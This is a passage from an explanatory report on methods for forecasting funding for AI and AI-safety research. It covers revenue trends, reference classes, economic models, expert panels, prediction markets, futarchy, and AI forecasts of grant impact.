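OpenAI, by contrast, has recently fallen short of its projections. Its revenue rose by around 50% in the third quarter of 2026, to $10 billion (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount*, 2026). But its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, and its performance for the quarter was nearly 20% below internal projections (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026). If December is similar, fourth-quarter revenue will be about $12.5 billion, compared with the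 $15 billion it would have reached by repeating the third quarter's growth.

The starting figure can be wrong too. Press reports in September put OpenAI's annualised revenue near $70 billion, but *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) gives the true figure as $50 billion. A forecast based on the reported figure would have started 40% too high, and a trend line with $70 billion as its last point would also have overstated the growth rate.

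The AI Futures Project ties revenue to what AI can do instead of to the calendar. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score, and finds that the leading developer's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points:

$$R = R_0 \times 10^{(E - E_0)/15}$$

$R_0$ and $E_0$ are today's revenue and score, and $E$ is a future score. The forecaster predicts the score first, then converts it into revenue. The forecast can therefore account for slower data-centre construction, or for AI speeding up its own development, because either would change the score.

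When the AI Futures Project published this method in mid-2026, the score was rising by about 15 points a year, which implies tenfold yearly growth in revenue. The forecasters expected a slowdown, so they used five- to sevenfold growth instead. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue provides a small test of both estimates. Starting from second-quarter revenue of about $11.5 billion, tenfold yearly growth would give $20.5 billion, and five- to sevenfold growth would give $17.3 billion to $18.8 billion. The actual figure was $16.96 billion, which is below both estimates but closer to the forecasters' adjusted range.

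The AI Futures Project notes that the method leaves out how much compute a company uses to serve customers and what margin it earns. The method also predicts the leading company's revenue but not which company will lead, which matters a lot to OpenAI's investors. The group built the method to estimate when AI will automate programming, so nobody has yet tested it properly as a funding forecast.

### Counting comparable cases

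A *reference class* is a set of comparable past cases whose outcomes give a starting probability. The forecaster chooses the class before looking at the outcomes, counts how often funding continued, and adjusts the probability for how the new case differs.

If funding has a 20% chance of ending each year, it lasts five years in about a third of cases:

$$0.8^5 = 0.33$$

Half of such programmes end within about three years. At a 10% yearly chance, 59% would last five years, and at 5%, 77% would.

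The calculation assumes that every programme faces the same risk. Suppose instead that half of them have a 5% chance of ending each year and half have a 35% chance. The average is still 20% in the first year, but 44% of programmes last five years. By then, most of the survivors are from the low-risk half, and the average chance of ending in the sixth year is only 9%. A programme's age therefore helps predict whether it will continue, even if no programme's own risk falls with age.

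AI safety offers few cases for estimating how often funders stop giving. Five prominent funders were active in 2022: Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and the FTX Future Fund. Four of the five were still giving four years later, which implies a yearly risk of stopping of about 5%. But with five cases, the 90% interval for the chance that a funder stops within four years runs from 1% to 66%. The list probably understates the risk, because people forget small funds that closed quietly.

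A different reference class can give a very different answer. The FTX Future Fund was one of the five but accounted for much more than a fifth of their money. A class of foundations without an endowment, financed by one young company, would have given a higher risk for FTX but contained hardly any cases. A class of all charitable foundations would have thousands of cases, most of them irrelevant. This problem has no general solution, but a forecaster can calculate the answer for two or three sensible classes and treat the gap between them as part of the uncertainty.

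In December 2025, Goldman Sachs forecast AI capital spending by comparing it with past technology booms. AI spending had recently equalled 0.8% of GDP, while spending in other booms of the past 150 years peaked at 1.5% or more. Matching the late-1990s telecom boom would take $700 billion in 2026. The bank concluded that spending could exceed the $527 billion consensus forecast by as much as $200 billion, an estimate that turned out to be close to right.

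The same reference class gives less reason to expect the growth to last. Telecom investment fell sharply after its peak, and AI spending has now reached the level of that peak. A forecaster who used the class to predict further growth in 2025 should therefore also use it to predict some risk of a fall in 2027, unless they have a reason other than the recent growth to think AI is different.

### Gartner's hype cycle

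The best-known reference class for new technologies is probably the *hype cycle*, a model from the consultancy Gartner. Expectations rise to a peak, fall into a "trough of disillusionment" and then recover as people find practical uses. The model seems to imply that a field that loses funding will regain it in time.

The evidence for that pattern is weak. In 2016, the investor Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's yearly charts and found that only a handful of the more than 200 technologies on them moved through the cycle roughly as the model predicts. More than 50 appeared for a single year. In an academic review that year, Ozgur Dedehayir and Martin Steinert found inconsistencies between the model and Gartner's own reports. The Economist estimated in 2024 that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole cycle, and that about six in ten of those that fall into the trough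 never come out.

Gartner's curve also tracks expectations, which can fall while spending rises. Analysts used their judgement to place technologies on the curve, so a researcher can't easily check whether a technology was at its peak. For a field that has just lost its funding, The Economist's six-in-ten figure is a more useful starting point than the curve.

### Building a forecast from an economic model

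An economic model, such as directed technical change, forecasts funding from the incentives to spend. The forecaster estimates each topic's market size, the value a company could capture, the cost and the chance of success, then predicts that companies will fund the most profitable topics until they run out of money, staff or chips.

An economic model can answer questions that a trend can't. If a new law made developers pay for the damage their agents cause, past safety spending would be a poor guide to future spending, but a model could at least show which kinds of safety work had become profitable. It can also explain why companies invest so much in coding and so little in tools that check medical studies.

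An economic model is much worse at predicting amounts, because outsiders can't see the most important inputs. They can see Anthropic's revenue, number of large customers and compute bill, but not what customers would have paid, the cost of research on each topic, its chance of success, or its value to Anthropic's own laboratory. In the invented example of the study checker, the company loses $56 million if it captures 5% of the value and makes a profit of $34 million if it captures 8%. A forecaster who guessed 8% instead of 5% would predict that the company builds the checker.

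Estimates from other industries differ too much to fill the gap. If the response to market size found by Dubois and colleagues held for AI, doubling the market for a capability would lead to 17% more products. Acemoglu and Linn estimated that a 1% larger market brings about 4% more products. If their estimate held instead, doubling the market would lead to about 16 times as many products as before.

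Goldman Sachs avoided these inputs in a 2026 forecast by starting from chip sales. It took its forecast of Nvidia's revenue, assumed that Nvidia would receive 75% of all spending on AI compute, and added the cost of the data centres and power that the chips would need. This gave a total of $765 billion in 2026, including $494 billion for compute, and a total of about $1.6 trillion in 2031.

A forecaster can use these assumptions to check the forecast against physical limits. At Goldman Sachs's assumed price of $80,500 per chip, $494 billion would buy about six million chips. At 3,000 watts each, they would need around 18 gigawatts, and the forecaster could ask whether power companies can supply that much. If Nvidia's share were 65% instead of 75%, forecast spending on compute in 2026 would rise to $570 billion.

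But this forecast is only as accurate as the forecast of Nvidia's sales. It estimates construction from chip sales and doesn't model why anyone buys the chips, so it wouldn't have predicted the flat spending of 2023 and wouldn't predict a future fall in demand. For 2030 it gives $1.6 trillion, somewhat above the analysts' consensus and less than a quarter of what Epoch AI's trend implies. The forecasts cover different spending, but that can't explain most of the difference.

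### Predicting topics from publications

Researchers have also tried to predict which topics scientists will study next. In *Predicting the Future of AI with AI*, Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues (2022) built a network of over 64,000 concepts from more than 100,000 papers. They linked two concepts if the same paper mentioned both in its title or abstract. They then tested how well forecasting methods could use the network as it stood in an earlier year to predict which unlinked pairs would be linked one to five years later.

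The best methods scored above 0.9 on AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen pair of concepts that became linked ranks above a randomly chosen pair that didn't. Guessing would score 0.5. The researchers were surprised that the strongest methods used features people chose, such as how many neighbours two concepts shared, rather than having a neural network learn everything from the data. In 2024, Xuemei Gu and Krenn extended the approach to more than 21 million papers and predicted which new pairs would attract many citations, again with AUC above 0.9 in most tests.

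When new links are rare, a method with a high AUC can still be wrong about most of the links it predicts. Suppose one pair in 1,000 becomes linked, and a method catches 80% of those pairs while wrongly flagging 10% of the others. In a million pairs, it would flag 800 correctly and 99,900 incorrectly, so fewer than one in 100 of its predictions would come true. Predictions at the very top of the ranking should be more accurate, but a funder would still need an expert to read the list.

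The gap between a new link and a funded field is larger. Two concepts count as linked after a few papers, which a doctoral student can write without a grant for the topic. Citations are a closer measure of importance, but they don't measure funding either. Some of the best-funded work hardly appears in papers because companies keep profitable methods secret. The number of papers on a topic can even fall when the topic becomes valuable enough to hide.

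To predict funding from papers, someone would need to match topics to grants and company budgets, then test whether the number of papers grew before funding did. Grant databases would make part of this possible for governments and donors, but company spending would be much harder to match because AI developers don't publish budgets by topic.

### Interpretability and coding compared

The methods give different forecasts for interpretability funding, and the differences would matter to anyone planning a career in the field. They mostly predict that coding research will keep its funding, but differ on whether it will stay profitable.

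| Method | Interpretability | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Trend | Between 1.5 and 11 times as much in two years, depending on the series | Fast growth, but slower than in 2023 to 2025 |
| Comparable cases | Most large safety funders lasted at least four years; OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted ten months | Lisp machines lost their market to cheaper computers |
| Economic model | Few buyers for the search for hidden goals, more for reliability | Many buyers, quick tests and internal use |
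| Publications | A well-represented topic in companies' safety papers | Little guidance, because companies keep their best methods secret |

No consistent series tracks spending on interpretability, so a trend forecast has to use growth rates from related series. The number of technical safety researchers was growing by 21% a year, and at that rate spending would be about 1.5 times as high after two years. Donors' expected giving to AI safety rose 3.3-fold in one year, which would make spending almost 11 times as high over the same period. The lower estimate is probably more accurate, because the donor series has only two points and the second is a projection.

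The economic model is a reason to expect the mix of interpretability funding to change. Funding for work that companies such as Goodfire can sell could grow quickly, so total spending could rise even while money for the search for hidden goals shrank.

How long funding lasts depends partly on how many funders there are and whether they would stop at the same time. Suppose interpretability has three funders, each with a 30% chance of stopping within five years. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all three stop is 2.7%. Now suppose there is a 20% chance of an AI crash, and that each funder has a 70% chance of stopping if it happens and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Each funder still has a 30% chance of stopping overall, but the chance of losing all three rises to 7.5%. These percentages are guesses, but the second calculation is the better guide because so many safety donors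 own AI shares.

For coding, the main disagreement is between the economic model and the Lisp machine comparison. Cheap models could take away the profit margins of today's leading companies, but AI companies would still want better coding tools for their own research. Coding research will therefore very likely still be funded in 2031. It is less certain that Anthropic or OpenAI will fund it, because that also depends on which companies survive.

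## Forecasting funding with expert panels, prediction markets and AI systems

Expert panels and prediction markets collect judgements from people who may know things a trend line can't include, such as a rumour that a foundation's director is about to resign. AI forecasting systems instead search the web for evidence and estimate a probability from it.

In a prediction market, people buy and sell bets on an outcome. If a bet that pays $1 when a grant is renewed costs 70 cents, the price implies about a 70% chance of renewal.

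### Writing a question with a clear answer

Nobody can score a forecast if people still disagree about the answer after the deadline. This could happen with Manifold's *Will non-profit funding for AI safety reach 100 billion US dollars*, which covers any year before 2030. Manifold's users bet with play money, and the market's probability was 38%, apparently from only five traders. Donors are expected to give about $1.8 billion in 2026, so their funding would have to grow roughly 55-fold in three years.

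The question doesn't define AI safety, and "non-profit funding" could mean money from nonprofits or money for them. Its author will use whichever estimates seem most credible. A panel of moderators can overrule the author only if its estimate differs from the author's by more than a factor of ten. The author could therefore answer yes on an estimate of $100 billion even if the panel thought the total was $11 billion.

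A better question would be "On 30 June 2028, will Coefficient Giving's public database list at least $1 billion in grants with 2027 award dates from its main AI fund?"

| | Original question | Rewritten question |
|---|---|---|
| Whose money | Unclear | Coefficient Giving's main AI fund |
| What counts as safety | Undefined | Every grant from that fund |
| Stage of payment | Unclear | Awarded, whether or not the recipient has spent it |
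| Period | Any year before 2030 | 2027 |
| Source | Estimates the author finds credible | The funder's database on 30 June 2028 |

A forecasting question about funding should count multi-year grants in full in the year of the award and treat a renamed fund as the same fund. The second rule matters because Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving while a public forecasting question about its 2025 grants was still unresolved.

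The rewritten question is easier to answer but covers less. It would miss a new donor who gave $5 billion, so someone who wants the field's total would have to ask about other funders too. It also doesn't measure how long funding lasts. To measure that, a forecaster could ask how many of the fund's ten largest recipients in 2026 will receive another grant in each of the next three years.

Questions about announcements can be especially misleading. Manifold's *Will the OpenAI Non-Profit become a major AI Safety research funder* would have resolved yes if the nonprofit had announced in 2025 that safety research would be one of its main funding areas, even if it had given no money. The question also depended on OpenAI's restructuring, which lawsuits delayed. According to a later comment on Manifold, the author had to add rules in case the courts had not decided by the end of the year.

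### Scoring forecasts

The Brier score measures the accuracy of yes-or-no forecasts. It is the average squared difference between each probability ($p_i$) and the outcome ($o_i$), which is 1 for yes and 0 for no:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

A perfect score is 0, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25.

A survey of 421 people provides a short example. The survey, which Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses, asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the danger from its models during 2025. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings, so the score is

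$$\frac{0.4^2 + 0.35^2 + 0.7^2}{3} \approx 0.26$$

That is slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill. A fourth question, about persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI removed the category.

Lower Brier scores are better, and forecasters minimize their expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes a grant has a 70% chance of renewal expects to score 0.21 by saying 70%, but 0.30 by saying 100%.

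However, a low score doesn't necessarily show skill. If funders renew nine grants in ten, a forecaster who knows nothing about individual grants can give every grant a 90% chance of renewal and score 0.09. A useful forecaster would have to score below that.

### What panels have predicted

The nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of 339 experts from universities, AI companies and policy organisations. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the median expert expected private investment in AI to reach $260 billion a year by 2030, up from $130 billion in 2024. That implies growth of about 12% a year.

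Investment appears to have passed the 2030 forecast almost immediately. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) found that private AI investment grew by 127.5% in 2025, which would bring $130 billion to about $296 billion before adjusting for inflation. The median could still be right if investment falls by 2030, but few of the experts probably expected such a rise and fall.

In late 2025, the panel's median expert expected the world's largest data centres to have 92 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2030, compared with 36 gigawatts in 2024, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments, expected 86 gigawatts. These forecasts are a rough guide to capital spending but not to how much of the capacity researchers will use.

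Few public forecasts of safety funding exist. The panel's published results from its first four surveys are mostly about AI's capabilities, adoption and commercial growth, although the Forecasting Research Institute planned later surveys on markets and on AI safety. Most of the numerical forecasts of safety grants come from Metaculus, a site that combines volunteers' forecasts, and they are all about one funder.

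| Forecast | Forecasters | Median | Outcome or latest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's AI risk grants in 2021 | 27 | $50 million | $64 million |
| Open Philanthropy's AI risk grants in 2025 | 23 | $76 million | Probably $140 million to $400 million |
| Open Philanthropy's AI risk grants in 2030 | 20 | $142 million | Not yet known |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 | Up to 421 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

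The first forecast, from Metaculus' *How much will Open Philanthropy grant in their focus area* (2021), was reasonably good. The outcome fell within the middle half of the combined forecast, which ran from $31 million to $96 million.

The 2025 forecast was probably much too low. The middle half of the forecast in Metaculus' *How much money will Open Philanthropy grant towards AI risk reduction* (2021) ran from $46 million to $119 million. The true figure is probably between the $140 million from Coefficient Giving's technical safety team and the $400 million from its two relevant funds. Even the Metaculus median for 2030, as of November 2025, is about equal to the technical team's 2025 grants.

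Charles Dillon, who wrote the questions about 2025 and 2030, advised against relying on the forecasts. Early on, each cause's forecast combined the views of only six to ten people, and Dillon wrote in *An analysis of Metaculus predictions of future EA resources* (2021) that he would trust an internal projection from Open Philanthropy much more. Yes-or-no questions might attract more forecasters. Among the Metaculus questions he checked from 2019 and 2020, yes-or-no questions had a median of 75 forecasters, compared with 38 for questions about amounts or dates.

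Dillon's analysis also shows how hard it was to predict whether a donor would keep giving. In 2021, forecasters gave a 62% chance that Sam Bankman-Fried would donate $1 billion by the end of 2030. After FTX's collapse, he almost certainly won't, which would give that forecast a score of 0.38.

Forecasts of AI companies' revenue were also too low. The survey's median of $16 billion was about half the real figure, partly because the survey gave an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion. Epoch AI calculated that tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion would have given $19.2 billion, still 37% too low. Nine forecasters on Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2025) did only slightly better than the survey, with a median of $18.2 billion.

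The same AI boom caused most of these errors, so they aren't independent. Forecasters can also be too optimistic. The Metaculus page for will_aldred and elifland's *What will be the US : China ratio for private investment in AI* (2023) lists a related question with a median forecast of $634 billion for all investment in AI companies in 2025. If that question uses Stanford's broader measure of corporate investment, the actual figure was probably under $500 billion.

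The panel's errors on AI benchmarks are only indirect evidence about its funding forecasts. The median expert expected the best score on a difficult programming test to reach 33% by the end of 2030, but a model reached that score soon after the survey closed. The panel may also underestimate spending. But the 421 people in the other survey were close on most benchmarks and still underestimated revenue by half, so skill at forecasting benchmarks may not carry over to financial forecasts.

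It isn't always clear whether a panel's answer is a probability. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that the institute had asked what percentage of panelists would choose each of three scenarios in 2030, then reported the answers as the chances of those scenarios. Funding questions could cause the same confusion, because a forecast that interpretability will get 30% of safety grants is an estimate of its share, not a probability.

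### Markets that choose between projects

A *conditional market* predicts what will happen if a funder makes a particular choice. The funder opens one market for each project, where traders bet on whether the project will succeed if chosen. It then picks the project whose market has the highest price and cancels all trades on the others. Robin Hanson, the economist who developed the idea, calls decision-making by such markets *futarchy*.

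In autumn 2025, Geodesic, an AI safety research start-up, used conditional markets to select projects for MARS, a research training programme in Cambridge, England. It believed this was the first public use of this method, known as futarchy, to choose specific research projects. Geodesic's *AI Safety Research Futarchy* (2025) describes nine proposals in three groups, with one winner from each group. Anyone could trade in the markets on Manifold for about two weeks.

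Each proposal had five yes-or-no outcomes. Two were about how many upvotes a post on the forum LessWrong would get, and the other three were about publishing a paper, getting it into a leading conference and having other papers cite it ten times. Geodesic averaged the five prices to choose the winners.

A trader pointed out a flaw in the averaging. Some outcomes were conditional on others, so the market for conference acceptance counted only if there was a paper. Suppose project A has an 80% chance of producing a paper, which would then have a 50% chance each of being accepted and of getting ten citations. Project B has a 20% chance of producing a paper, but that paper would certainly be accepted and get ten citations. B has the higher average (73% to 60%), although A is twice as likely to end up with an accepted paper. Geodesic confirmed that B would win, but thought such a case was unlikely.

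The markets produced a decision, and Geodesic announced three winners without reporting the trading volume. The deadline for citations could be up to 21 months after the programme began, so some markets may stay open until 2027. Even then, the results will show only how well the markets predicted the three winners' performance, because nobody will know how the other six would have done.

### Why a conditional price isn't the effect of funding

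A project likely to succeed with a donor's funding may be just as likely to succeed without it. The MARS markets compared projects with one another, so they couldn't show how much being chosen would help any of them.

A second market on what happens if the donor doesn't fund the project wouldn't necessarily solve this. Suppose half of all applicants are strong and half are weak, and the donor can usually tell which are which but traders can't.

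| Applicant | Chance that the donor funds it | Success with a grant | Success without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| Weak | 20% | 20% | 10% |

A grant raises a strong or weak applicant's chance of success by ten percentage points. But 80% of funded applicants are strong, so 52% of them succeed, compared with 18% of unfunded applicants. Well-informed traders would therefore set prices for the two groups 34 points apart, and 24 of those points would come from the donor choosing stronger applicants rather than from the grant.

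One solution is to let the market make the decision, so that the donor's private opinion has no effect. A comment on *Quick proposal futarchy regrantor using Manifund* argues that a purely advisory market loses this advantage. But even a binding market might not solve the problem completely, because a project wins only if other traders think highly of it, which makes winning evidence that the project is good.

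A more reliable solution is to fund some projects at random and pay out only on bets on those projects. Funded and unfunded applicants would then be equally strong on average, and the gap in the example would be the correct ten points. However, the donor would sometimes have to fund a worse project. Geodesic decided against this for MARS because it was choosing between similar options, the market made the decision, and the mentors were also trading.

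### Manipulating a small market

Applicants have a reason to manipulate a market that determines their funding. Other traders can profit by correcting a false price, but this protection is weaker in conditional markets because they cancel trades on projects that don't get funded.

If supporters of one project bet against its rival until the rival's price falls and it loses the grant, the market returns their money, so the sabotage costs them nothing. A trader who knows that the rival is underpriced can bet on it, but profits only if it wins. Supporters who push up their own project's price risk more, because if it wins they will be holding overpriced bets. With play money, though, that loss would be trivial compared with a real grant.

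Evidence from ordinary prediction markets suggests that price distortions can last. Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi made random trades in 817 markets and could still see the effects on prices 60 days later. Markets with more traders were harder to manipulate.

The outcome can also be easier to manipulate than the market price. A team could ask friends to upvote its post or cite its paper. Whoever resolves the question may also have a stake in the answer. Manifold's *Which forecasting projects/organizations will be recommended a grant from Open Philanthropy* listed Manifold as a possible recipient, and Manifold was responsible for resolving the question. Tying the answer to Open Philanthropy's public database left Manifold little room to favour itself.

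### AI forecasts of 18 grant proposals

In the summer of 2026, the company FutureSearch used its AI forecasting tool to estimate how much donations would help 18 AI safety projects. For each project, the tool estimated the chance of a chosen outcome by the end of 2028 if a donor gave nothing, part of what the project had asked for, or the full amount. The aim was to measure the effect of the money without treating the donor's decision as evidence that the project was good.

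FutureSearch chose outcomes in which someone outside the project acts on its work and leaves a public record, such as a government agency citing its research. The system averaged 78 searches per proposal.

| Project | Outcome | Full request | Chance with nothing | Chance with full amount | Gain per $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, a campaign group | 250 members of parliament outside the US back its statements | $1 million | 39% | 70% | 3.1 points |
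| AI Safety Camp, a training programme | Safety organisations adopt two of its results | $50,000 | 16% | 26% | 20 points |
| Forethought, a research group | Two official documents use its research | $2.9 million | 12% | 21% | 0.3 points |
| Timaeus, an interpretability group | Two other safety groups use its methods | $589,000 | 46% | 49% | 0.5 points |

ControlAI had the largest gain of the 18, at 31 points, while AI Safety Camp had the largest gain per dollar. Neither is necessarily the best use of a donation, because the outcomes aren't equally valuable. The choice of outcome also favours work that leaves a public record, so a donor who followed the ranking might fund campaigns over theoretical research partly because signatures are easy to count.

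A small gain can have several explanations. The system found that Timaeus had merged into a larger nonprofit, so its old request no longer matched its needs. Other projects already had some money, and if one donor gave nothing, another might fund them instead. For one researcher, the system's output suggested that a full grant could crowd out later ones.

FutureSearch has not yet been able to properly test these forecasts, because the deadline is two years away. Even the final results will be hard to interpret, because each project's outcome will be seen at only one level of funding. The probabilities add up to about 5.9 successes if none of the 18 projects gets the money and 8.5 if all do. Chance alone would typically change the total by about two, even if the outcomes were independent.

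The system's forecasts probably aren't independent. It lowered many of them based on the same assumption, that governments and AI companies rarely give outsiders formal credit for their work. If that assumption is wrong, many of the forecasts will be too low.

### Forecasts that change funding

A funding forecast can change the outcome if funders believe it. Donors who expect others to pay may give less, which makes a prediction of generous funding less likely to come true.

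Suppose a field's existing donors would give $100 million if they expected no other money, but would give 50 cents less for every dollar they expect the total to exceed $100 million. New donors are about to give $80 million. A forecaster who adds the two amounts predicts $180 million. If the existing donors believe this, they cut their giving to $60 million and the total is $140 million. A forecast of about $153 million would come true, because the existing donors would then give about $73 million. But if the new donors gave nothing after all, the field would get about $73 million, which is $27 million less than if nobody had made a forecast.

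*Live models and dashboards of anticipated AI wealth* describes forecasts of how much money from AI fortunes will reach charities. The forecasts are meant to help donors decide where to give and safety groups decide how fast to hire. Their ranges come from a model that has not been tested against past outcomes. If many groups hired based on the same forecast and it was too high, they would all run short of money at the same time. Some donors might respond to the forecasts by giving more before the new money arrives.

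Investors are often more willing to fund a company if they expect others to fund it too. For example, a start-up might need $1 billion for a data centre and have five possible investors, each willing to put in $200 million if the others do. A widely believed forecast that the start-up will raise the money could persuade all five to invest, while a forecast that it will fail could keep them all away. Either forecast would then come true, so its accuracy would be weak evidence that the forecaster understood the business.

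Forecasters can reduce this problem by predicting each funder's decision separately and stating what they assume the other funders will do. They could also record a private forecast before publishing anything and later compare it with the published one.

These reactions also give people different reasons to manipulate a forecast. A start-up seeking investment would benefit from a high forecast. A safety group might prefer a market forecast that its main donor will leave, because other donors may then step in.
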